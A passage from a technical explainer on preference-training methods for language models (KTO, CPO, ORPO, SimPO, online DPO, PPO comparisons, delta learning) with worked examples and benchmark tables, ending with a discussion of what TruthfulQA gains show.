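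KTO is well suited to tasks where a program can check correctness, because it learns from individual answers marked right or wrong. It can even use a prompt on which every sampled answer is wrong, which DPO can't do because it needs a right answer to pair with a wrong one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that the best policy under DPO can favor an answer that only a minority prefers. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B. With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by about 58. If B was 100 times as likely as A in the reference model, B remains more likely. This is a weak argument for KTO, since the best policy in two-stage RLHF has the same property with the same β.

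### CPO, ORPO and other ways to protect the chosen answer

The most direct way to counter displacement is to add a weighted SFT loss on the chosen answer, α · (−log π(y_w|x)), to the DPO loss. In the example, with α = 1, this added term would rise by 2 while the DPO term fell by only 0.38, so the total loss would go up.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) combines an imitation term with a version of DPO's loss that omits the reference model, which saves memory. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also omits the reference model, and it merges SFT and preference training into a single stage. Its loss is the SFT loss plus a term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers, where an answer with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p).

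An imitation term can make a separate SFT stage less necessary. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, applied preference training to the pretrained Mistral-7B without SFT. CPO, which has an imitation term, did about as well as it did after SFT on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 scores, while DPO and IPO did poorly. But KTO also worked without SFT, though it has no imitation term.

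The imitation term can outweigh the DPO term. Cho and colleagues calculate that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the imitation term pushes up the probability of the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does. Training with these settings is therefore mostly SFT on the chosen answers, and it has the weaknesses of imitation described in the first section.

DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues found that driving the rejected answer to zero still dominates its loss. Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits the benefit of doing so by replacing the rejected answer's probability with a mixture:

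λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half of its starting value. The update in the example would raise the loss from 0.693 to 0.761, so training would avoid it. Cho and colleagues prove that if every step lowers the loss on a single pair, the chosen answer's probability stays above 1 − λ times its starting value, which limits displacement but does not rule it out.

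### SimPO and length-normalized DPO

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a small change per token adds up to a large Δ in a long answer. Suppose the chosen answer in the example has 50 tokens and the rejected one 200. Then the falls of 2 and 12 are 0.04 and 0.06 per token, which is hardly a difference at all. Length-normalized DPO uses these averages:

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_w/n_w − Δ_l/n_l))

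where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens. Because averages are small, β has to be larger. The Allen Institute used this loss for Tülu 3 with β = 5, which would give the example a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644.

Another option is to estimate how much of a preference comes from length alone. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds ω(n_w − n_l) to the margin, where ω is a small reward per token. If the chosen answer is longer, this term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy needs to learn only the rest.

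Simple preference optimization (SimPO) averages over tokens too, but removes the reference model and adds a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x)/n_w − β log π(y_l|x)/n_l − γ)

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a mismatch in DPO that SimPO corrects. DPO's reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, while generation depends on the probability itself. Suppose the reference model finds the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, and training makes the two equally likely. With β = 0.1, DPO's margin is then 0.46 and its loss has dropped to 0.49, but the policy is still as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. SimPO's loss instead compares the policy's own log-probabilities for the two answers, each divided by the answer's length.

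SimPO also uses less memory than DPO, though *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges that DPO could match it if developers ran the reference model separately from training. The drawback of removing the reference model is that no part of the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Online and iterated DPO

All these losses can use a fixed dataset, but as the policy changes, the answers in that dataset become less like the ones it writes. Iterated DPO instead trains in rounds. In each round, the current policy answers a set of prompts, and a person, an AI judge or a checker labels pairs of answers. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy starts the next round. Online DPO repeats these steps for every batch. The loss stays the same, but the developer again pays for sampling and labels, so DPO loses much of its cost advantage over PPO.

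Fresh answers should also slow displacement, because a rejected answer that the policy wrote starts out fairly likely, so its probability takes longer to reach zero. Yan and colleagues tested this with prompts from MATH and two Baichuan2 models. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 was given the standard solution and picked the best and worst of eight answers from the model itself. Off-policy pairs used the standard solution as the chosen answer and an answer from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as the rejected one. The table gives the share of answers that received full marks from GPT-4, averaged over MATH and a Chinese mathematics test.

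| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (starting model) | No DPO (starting model) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Standard solution | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen's | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Standard solution | Qwen's | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs worked best for both models. Fully off-policy pairs lowered the 13B model's score by 5.4 points but raised the 33B model's by 2.1, so the distance between the data and the policy can't fully explain the 13B model's drop. Pairing a textbook solution with the model's own mistake, which Yan and colleagues describe as common in industry, helped neither model much.

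### When DPO and two-stage RLHF differ

With unlimited data and models that can represent anything, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that are optimal for some reward function. Real models have limited capacity, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods under that limit, while still assuming unlimited data. It measures each method by the true reward of its policy minus the KL penalty.

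| | Policy model can represent the best policy | Policy model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good, and sometimes better than online DPO too |
| Reward model can't | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

A weak reward model loses information that DPO would learn directly from the preference pairs. When the policy model is weak but the reward model is accurate, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO finds the one that best predicts the preference labels, which may be different. If both models have exactly the same limitations, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

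Shi and colleagues think the policy model is more likely to fall short than the reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token, which requires knowing how well answers that begin this way tend to turn out. For mathematics and code, a reliable checker gives the true reward directly, so these tasks belong in the top row of the table. The theory therefore predicts that reinforcement learning with a good checker will do at least as well as DPO if the optimization succeeds.

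When data is limited, DPO can have a larger error than a method that learns a separate reward model, even when both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which the true reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. From n pairs, a reward model can reach an error of about k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is about d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 20, DPO's error is about seven times as large, ignoring constant factors. DPO's error is larger because it has to learn the reward combined with the reference model's output probabilities, and the combination no longer depends on only k features.

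However, the k log(d)/n result needs a search over sets of features that is impractical for large d. They prove only an error of about √(k log(d)/n) for a practical method, and this guarantee is weaker than DPO's own at the sample sizes where their lower limit on DPO's error applies. Their experiments provide more direct evidence. With a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, a separate reward model ranked answers better than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank. They also cite several recent papers, including *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), that find DPO an imperfect way to estimate rewards.

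The last difference is that the DPO loss does not depend on the probabilities of answers missing from the dataset. Take the three answers from the previous section, with reference probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, and suppose the dataset compares only A and B. With β = 1 and B ahead by a reward of 1, DPO requires B to be 1.36 times as likely as A. Probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 satisfy this, but so do 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, and the loss is the same for both even if C is a terrible answer.

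RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the Cs would appear in its samples. The KL penalty alone would be 1.77 for the second policy, and the reward model would also score C, though perhaps wrongly, since its training data didn't include C either. Raheja and Pochhi summarize a theorem showing that offline methods such as DPO need data that covers the answers of every possible policy to be sure of finding the best one, while online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only the best policy's answers. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) combines DPO's loss on the fixed pairs with a KL penalty measured on new samples from the policy, which requires sampling but no new labels.

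## What comparison data and algorithm contribute to the result

Developers tend to change the data, the algorithm and the reward model together, so comparing their finished models can't show how much each change contributed. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed them one at a time. They started every run from the same SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute had trained from Meta's Llama 2, and tested every resulting model on the same 11 benchmarks. The results are dated, since Tülu 2 solved only 46% of GSM8K, but the study separates the effects of the three changes unusually cleanly.

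### Fourteen datasets

Ivison and colleagues first trained Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets. UltraFeedback gave the best result. Its answers come from 17 language models, and GPT-4 scored each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness. The best version of the dataset used the average of these scores to select the preferred answer.

| | Llama 2 13B (pretrained) | Tülu 2 (SFT) | After DPO on UltraFeedback |
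|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (MMLU) | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning (GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval+, MBPP+) | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the two coding tests are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra unit tests. SFT had already raised the coding score by 14.4 points, and DPO added only 0.8, about as much as solving two or three more HumanEval+ problems. The gain in truthfulness was much larger, and it didn't come from training on the test questions, because this version of UltraFeedback leaves out TruthfulQA's questions. None of the 14 datasets changed the MMLU score by more than 0.7 points.

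Half of the datasets lowered the coding score. The table shows ten of the 14, and its last column is the average over all categories, including safety and instruction following.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2 SFT) | | | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
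| StackExchange | Votes on posts | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on posts | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People, quality by quality | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 58.0 |
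| PRM800K | Correctness | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | AI judge | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, quality by quality | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 61.0 |

Training on half a million answer pairs from StackExchange lowered Tülu 2's coding score by 5.5 points, even though StackExchange includes the programmers' site Stack Overflow. One possible reason is that votes measure what readers liked, which isn't always the code that runs. Another is that people wrote the answers, so they are far from what Tülu 2 would write. The study doesn't separate these explanations. The coding scores are pass@10, so some of the drop may also come from less varied answers rather than lower accuracy on a single try.

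The best coding score came from one of the smallest datasets, PRM800K. The researchers paired two solutions to the same mathematics problem, one that reached the right answer and one that didn't. Training on these pairs raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points and the coding score by 1.5, but lowered the truthfulness score by 1.9.

### Human and AI labels

The three datasets with the highest averages, Nectar and two versions of UltraFeedback, all have AI labels. The best dataset with human labels, HH-RLHF, was 2.9 points behind UltraFeedback. But these datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it has both a human-labelled and a GPT-4-labelled version. The GPT-4 version averaged only 0.7 points higher, even with twice as many pairs. So using AI labels instead of human ones probably explains only a small part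 of UltraFeedback's lead.

How labelers judge answers seems to matter more. HelpSteer's labelers scored each answer separately on several qualities, and training on its 9,270 pairs worked as well as training on HH-RLHF's 158,530. The choice of labelers matters too. Training on the preferences of Chatbot Arena's volunteers lowered Tülu 2's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data.

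### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. They trained the DPO policy and PPO's reward model on the same pairs.

| Dataset | Reasoning: DPO | Reasoning: PPO | Coding: DPO | Coding: PPO | Truthfulness: DPO | Truthfulness: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
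| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

On average, PPO was 1.3 points better than DPO at reasoning and 2.9 points better at coding, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Over all the benchmarks, PPO was better by 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference.

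PPO's reasoning gain over DPO comes mostly from the Nectar dataset, and shrinks to 0.3 points without it. The coding gain is more consistent, but much of it comes from DPO making the model worse at coding. On three of the five datasets, DPO lowered the score below the SFT model's 45.1, which PPO never did. This fits the previous section's explanation of how DPO on a fixed dataset can make unchecked answers more likely.

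The study tuned DPO and PPO separately, so the models differ in more than their loss functions. It used β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO because those values had worked best in pilot runs, and the lower value let the DPO models move further from the reference model. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning without being shown how, which may account for some of the gain on word problems.

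Training on UltraFeedback took nine hours with DPO, while PPO took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model. Generating answers with the policy took over 95% of the PPO training time.

### Larger reward models

Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Tülu 2's GSM8K score after PPO from 53% to 58%. The coding score barely changed, going from 47.7 to 47.3, and the average over all the benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points.

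The larger reward model was considerably better at judging answers. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% to 67%, compared with 60.5% when the smaller one picked. PPO with the larger reward model achieved only a little over half of that 21-point gain. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a more varied mixture of about 260,000 pairs raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO with this reward model gave slightly worse results than before.

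Ivison and colleagues then tried PPO with prompts more similar to the test questions. With questions from GSM8K's training set and the larger reward model, the GSM8K score reached 62%. Mixing mathematics and coding prompts into the general set did not consistently improve results.

The small coding gain disappeared when the main experiments were repeated with an SFT model trained from the newer Llama 3 8B. Coding fell from 56.4 to 55.6 with DPO and to 55.0 with PPO and the larger reward model. Reasoning fell from 58.6 to 56.2 with DPO but rose to 60.8 with PPO. Truthfulness again improved by more than 12 points with both methods. When PPO used the extra mathematics and coding prompts, this model's reasoning score dropped to 40.6.

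Across the study, changing the dataset shifted the average score by up to 9.5 points, while changing the algorithm or reward model shifted it by about one point.

### Delta learning

UltraFeedback's effectiveness does not seem to depend on strong models having written many of its answers. Ivison and colleagues split the dataset into three sets of 10,000 prompts, according to the strength of the models that wrote the answers. The average score was 57.3 with the strongest models, which included GPT-4, 58.1 with the middle group and 57.5 with the weakest.

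Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers drives preference training. On this account, a pair can improve a model even when the model could have written a better answer than either.

The simplest experiment defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the model was imitating answers with fewer headings than its own. But DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged.

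A more realistic test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used the prompts that the Allen Institute had used for Tülu 3. In the original recipe, strong models wrote the answers and GPT-4o scored them, which cost about $10,000. In the new recipe, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected answer, and no judge scored them.

| | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | DPO on Tülu 3's pairs | DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B |
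|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 57.7 |
| DROP | 61.2 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

The MATH result is weaker evidence than the GSM8K results that a model can improve by training on weaker models' answers. Qwen 2.5 3B is no better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu's score. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7, just below Tülu's 76.0. Training Tülu on pairs in which the 3B model's answer was preferred to that of Llama 3.2 1B raised its score to 81.5. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B, which score 66.2 and 39.2, still raised it to 79.8.

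Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The results improved as the gap in quality between the two models' answers grew, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of either the 32B or the 14B model. In both cases, training made Tülu less likely to produce the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Both sets of answers were much better than anything Tülu would write, so DPO may have been training it away from good answers.

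They prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. Such a classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let α be the cosine of this angle, so that 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means guessing. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher's direction and away from the worse one's. The theorem requires

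(α_better − α_worse) · (1 − α_student²) − α_student · s > 0

where s measures how closely the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's own errors. Suppose the student has α = 0.8, which is 80% accuracy, and the teachers have 0.3 and 0.1, which are 60% and 53%. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the condition holds unless s reaches 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, which puts s near zero, and the student then improves if training stops in time. Language models learn from much the same text, though, so their errors may well be related.

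### How much of the gap is correctness

Labeling the larger model's answer as the chosen one is noisy. In Geng and colleagues' data, this label matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks such labels against known answers. Exact match could rank only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both answers in the other pairs were wrong. Among the ranked pairs, the label was right for 84.5% to 89.1% of agentic tasks but only about 66% of reasoning tasks. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs that favored a 7B ZeroSearch model's answers over a 3B one's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, by 1.3 points.

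In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B. SFT on mathematics solutions from the weaker s1-7B made the model worse, but DPO on pairs with those solutions as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected improved it about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1 solutions with checked answers. Taking the chosen solutions from stronger models added little in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but steadily improved code and science scores.

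They then took all the answers from one model, Nemotron-4B, and varied only which answers in each pair were correct. Nemotron-8B scored 71.1% on mathematics before this training. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised the score to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong answer to another raised it to 71.9%. Even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones raised the score. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But wrong answers should have worse reasoning on average, so the reversed pairs should have lowered the score. Part of the gain may come from something that all four sets of pairs share, such as practice with the format.

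### OLMo 3 and Instella-MoE

The Allen Institute used delta learning for OLMo 3 Think, the version of OLMo 3 that writes long reasoning traces. After the initial SFT, further SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B made the model worse. But DPO on pairs in which a Qwen3-32B trace was preferred to one from Qwen3-0.6B improved most scores.

| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: after DPO | 32B: SFT | 32B: after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
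| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

Repeated runs of the same model typically differed by about half a point on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on LiveCodeBench, so sampling noise doesn't explain these gains. The test settings might explain some of them. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues at the chipmaker AMD retested the 7B model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). In their tests, DPO raised the AIME 2024 score by 0.1 points instead of 5.0, and LiveCodeBench by 2.9 instead of 7.3. MATH rose by 0.8 instead of falling by 2.0.

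AMD trained its Instella-MoE model with DPO on 150,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, and at first this left it less accurate than the SFT model. The same recipe had not reduced the accuracy of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Instella-MoE is a mixture of experts. In nearly every layer, a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small networks, so only 2.8 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters are active for each token.

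During earlier training, an extra loss term and a bias on each expert's routing score, adjusted after every step, had spread tokens evenly across the experts. Both mechanisms had settings suited to much higher learning rates. DPO's peak learning rate was more than a thousand times lower than that of SFT, so balancing could reroute tokens faster than the experts could adapt. With balancing on, 54% of tokens ended up with a different top expert than in the SFT model, compared with 5% when both mechanisms were off.

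Switching them off also fixed the accuracy. The average over 12 tests rose from 71.6 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO. LiveCodeBench rose from 48.7 to 53.4 and AIME 2025 from 71.4 to 73.2, while HumanEval+ was almost unchanged. IFEval fell by 4.4 points; it had also fallen in both OLMo 3 models. Training a model to prefer Qwen3-32B's traces over Qwen3-0.6B's apparently does little to improve how well it follows exact instructions.

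### When two models write all the pairs

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (October 2026) reported much worse results for pairs from two fixed models. They started with the preference data for OLMo2-1B, in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts and generated new answers with five pairings of a larger and a smaller model.

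| | OLMo2-1B-SFT | Change with many models and a judge | Average change with two fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.9 | +6.3 | +0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 14.6 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 26.9 | +4.5 | +0.3 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | +7.8 | −0.3 |
| Average | 38.8 | +4.8 | −0.1 |

Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained more on average from the judged data than from a fixed pair of Qwen3 models. The advantage was smaller for some of them. Mistral-7B gained only 0.5 points from the judged data.

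Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality, and DPO can't tell which difference it should learn. Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a box around the final number. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's answers that have it, and p_r the share for the smaller model. Someone who saw only this feature could guess which answer was the chosen one with accuracy

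Acc = ½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model boxes its answer 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, exactly one answer has a box in 62% of pairs. The boxed answer is the chosen one in 56% of all pairs and the rejected one in 6%. In the other 38%, the guess is random and right half the time, so picking the boxed answer whenever there is only one gives an overall accuracy of 56% + 19% = 75%.

More data doesn't help, because the two models keep the same habits on every prompt. Averages can also hide the problem. If the larger model boxes more answers in mathematics and the smaller one boxes more in science, the gap over the whole dataset may be zero, even though boxing still predicts the label within each subject. When many models supply the answers, the same habit appears sometimes on the chosen side and sometimes on the rejected side, so the accuracy of predicting the label from it falls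 back towards 50%, unless better models share the habit.

Curci and colleagues found such shortcuts in their data. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the judged data the chosen answer was longer in 55%. The OLMo 2 pairings had no such length bias, but on GSM8K questions a simple classifier could still tell chosen answers from rejected ones using only their formatting. It scored 83% for one of these pairings and 100% for another pair of models, where guessing would score 50%. During training, the policy also learned to rank the fixed pairs correctly far more often than the judged ones, but it did no better on the benchmarks. Geng and colleagues' model with 81 headings is an extreme case of a model learning style from its training pairs, though in that study the pairs were meant to teach style.

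This evidence is indirect, since nobody removed the style differences and trained again. The closest test used answers from nine models and chose the preferred ones by the models' benchmark scores instead of a judge. The average gain rose for three of the four models trained this way, mostly because of IFEval. For two of them, it rose from 0.6 to 1.5 points and from 0.8 to 2.0, compared with 3.2 and 3.8 points from the judged data. More variety therefore closed less than half of the gap for these two models, and the judge may account for much of the rest.

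The two studies are hard to reconcile. Geng and colleagues also trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger relative of OLMo2-1B, on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Its average score rose by 5.0 points, compared with 4.8 on the original judged data. Curci and colleagues did not test that pairing. They also report that fixed pairs seriously harmed performance at learning rates that worked well for the judged data, so the outcome may depend heavily on tuning. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, which generated OLMo 3's successful pairs, were one of the five pairings that improved OLMo2-1B so little, but in that experiment they answered without reasoning traces. A very small model's long trace may contain so many real mistakes that style matters less, though neither group has tested this.

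## Effects on question answering

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback raised Tülu 2's TruthfulQA score by 12.7 points and left its MMLU score almost unchanged. MMLU mostly measures whether a model can recall facts, while TruthfulQA measures whether it avoids popular falsehoods. Long answers can contain dozens of claims, and readers need some way to check them. Preference training can increase or reduce the number of errors in long answers, depending on what the labels reward.

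### Four methods from three starting points

Saeidi and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model. Every run used β = 0.1 and about 63,000 AI-labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The starting points were the pretrained model, the same model after SFT on UltraChat (200,000 examples written by GPT-3.5), and Mistral-Instruct, an instruction-tuned release. In the table, OpenBookQA contains school science questions and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions.

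| Start | Training | TruthfulQA | MMLU | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SFT | 43.7 | 60.9 | 43.2 | 85.2 | 26.8 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 44.8 | 59.9 | 46.0 | 85.3 | 30.6 |
| | SFT, then IPO | 41.4 | 59.9 | 45.0 | 84.8 | 31.3 |
| | SFT, then KTO | 45.9 | 59.5 | 47.0 | 85.9 | 34.7 |
| | SFT, then CPO | 45.1 | 59.1 | 44.0 | 84.3 | 27.9 |
| Pretrained | DPO | 51.2 | 63.1 | 49.4 | 86.8 | 36.0 |
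| | IPO | 52.3 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 86.8 | 19.9 |
| | KTO | 53.0 | 62.3 | 48.8 | 86.8 | 42.2 |
| | CPO | 50.0 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SFT | 49.5 | 61.0 | 48.4 | 86.0 | 37.7 |
| | DPO | 68.2 | 61.6 | 49.2 | 85.2 | 33.6 |
| | IPO | 67.0 | 60.7 | 48.2 | 85.9 | 38.1 |
| | KTO | 67.0 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 86.2 | 38.3 |
| | CPO | 63.9 | 60.5 | 46.8 | 85.0 | 38.5 |

In the last group, TruthfulQA is 49.5 in the SFT row and between 63.9 and 68.2 after preference training, while MMLU, OpenBookQA and BoolQ hardly differ. Most of the apparent gain on TruthfulQA is probably due to extra SFT lowering the comparison model's score. Saeidi and colleagues applied the preference methods directly to Mistral-Instruct, but the SFT row is a separate copy that they had trained further on UltraChat. *SimPO* reports 66.8 for Mistral-Instruct before preference training. Measured from there, DPO gained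 1.4 points, IPO and KTO gained 0.2, and CPO lost 2.9.

The middle group has a similar problem, since the tables have no row for the pretrained model. Still, skipping SFT on UltraChat gave better scores on all five tests, except for IPO on GSM8K. Only the first group compares each model with its real starting point. In that group, TruthfulQA scores changed by −2.4 to +2.2 points, and MMLU scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

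All four methods raised the GSM8K score when applied after SFT, which supports the abstract's conclusion that they improve mathematics. Starting from Mistral-Instruct, however, DPO scored 4.1 points below the SFT copy, and the other three scored less than a point above it. All four also scored below the 40.5 that *SimPO* reports for the untouched model.

Saeidi and colleagues also ran seven tests of commonsense and logic. Preference training after SFT raised the average score by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and most of the gain came from one test about sports. (The individual DPO scores average 68.3, compared with 66.1 for SFT, although the paper prints a DPO average below the SFT model's.) On MT-Bench, every method did best with only 1,000 to 10,000 of the training pairs.

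### What a TruthfulQA gain shows

TruthfulQA's questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance, and each comes with a list of true and false answers. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) counts an average of 3.5 true answers and 4.1 false ones per question. Saeidi and colleagues used a multiple-choice version called MC2, in which the model writes nothing. Software looks up the probability p that the model gives to each listed answer and computes

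MC2 = (sum of p over the true answers) / (sum of p over all the listed answers)

A model that assigned equal probability to all the listed answers would score about 46%, and the SFT model in the first group scored slightly lower. Among early language models, larger ones did worse because they reproduced human misconceptions more faithfully.

MC2 can rise even when the model's most likely answer stays the same. Suppose the two true answers to a question have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the two false ones 0.05 and 0.02. The score is 0.03/0.10 = 30%. If training halves the probability of both false answers, the score rises to 46%, but the most likely answer, at 0.025, is still false. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a stricter version, MC1, which depends only on the most likely answer and would be zero for this question both before and after training.

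Gains on MC2 after preference training are common but vary widely. In *SimPO*, DPO raised the TruthfulQA score from 40.4 to 53.1, a gain of 12.7 points, compared with 1.1 in Saeidi and colleagues' first group, although both used the same pretrained model, SFT data and preference data. One possible reason is that *SimPO* chose the best of several values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Scores also vary by method. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports 46.9 for CPO, 53.1 for DPO and 56.5 for KTO on Mistral-7B. In *SimPO*, none of these methods gained more than 1.7 points when applied to Mistral-Instruct, which already scored 66.8.

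Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may reflect real truthfulness. A model may have learned that breaking a mirror doesn't affect anyone's luck and still repeat the superstition because it is common in the training text. Preference training could make the model give the correct answer without adding any new facts. That would explain why TruthfulQA scores can rise while MMLU scores stay flat or fall, a pattern *FocalPO* (2025) also found. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers partly on truthfulness, so the labels directly reward truthful answers.

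Style is another possible cause. Graders of free-text answers count "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and with one prompt GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions. A model can therefore score higher on truthfulness by saying less. On MC2, training that favors careful, qualified sentences could also raise the score if the listed true answers are more carefully worded than the false ones.

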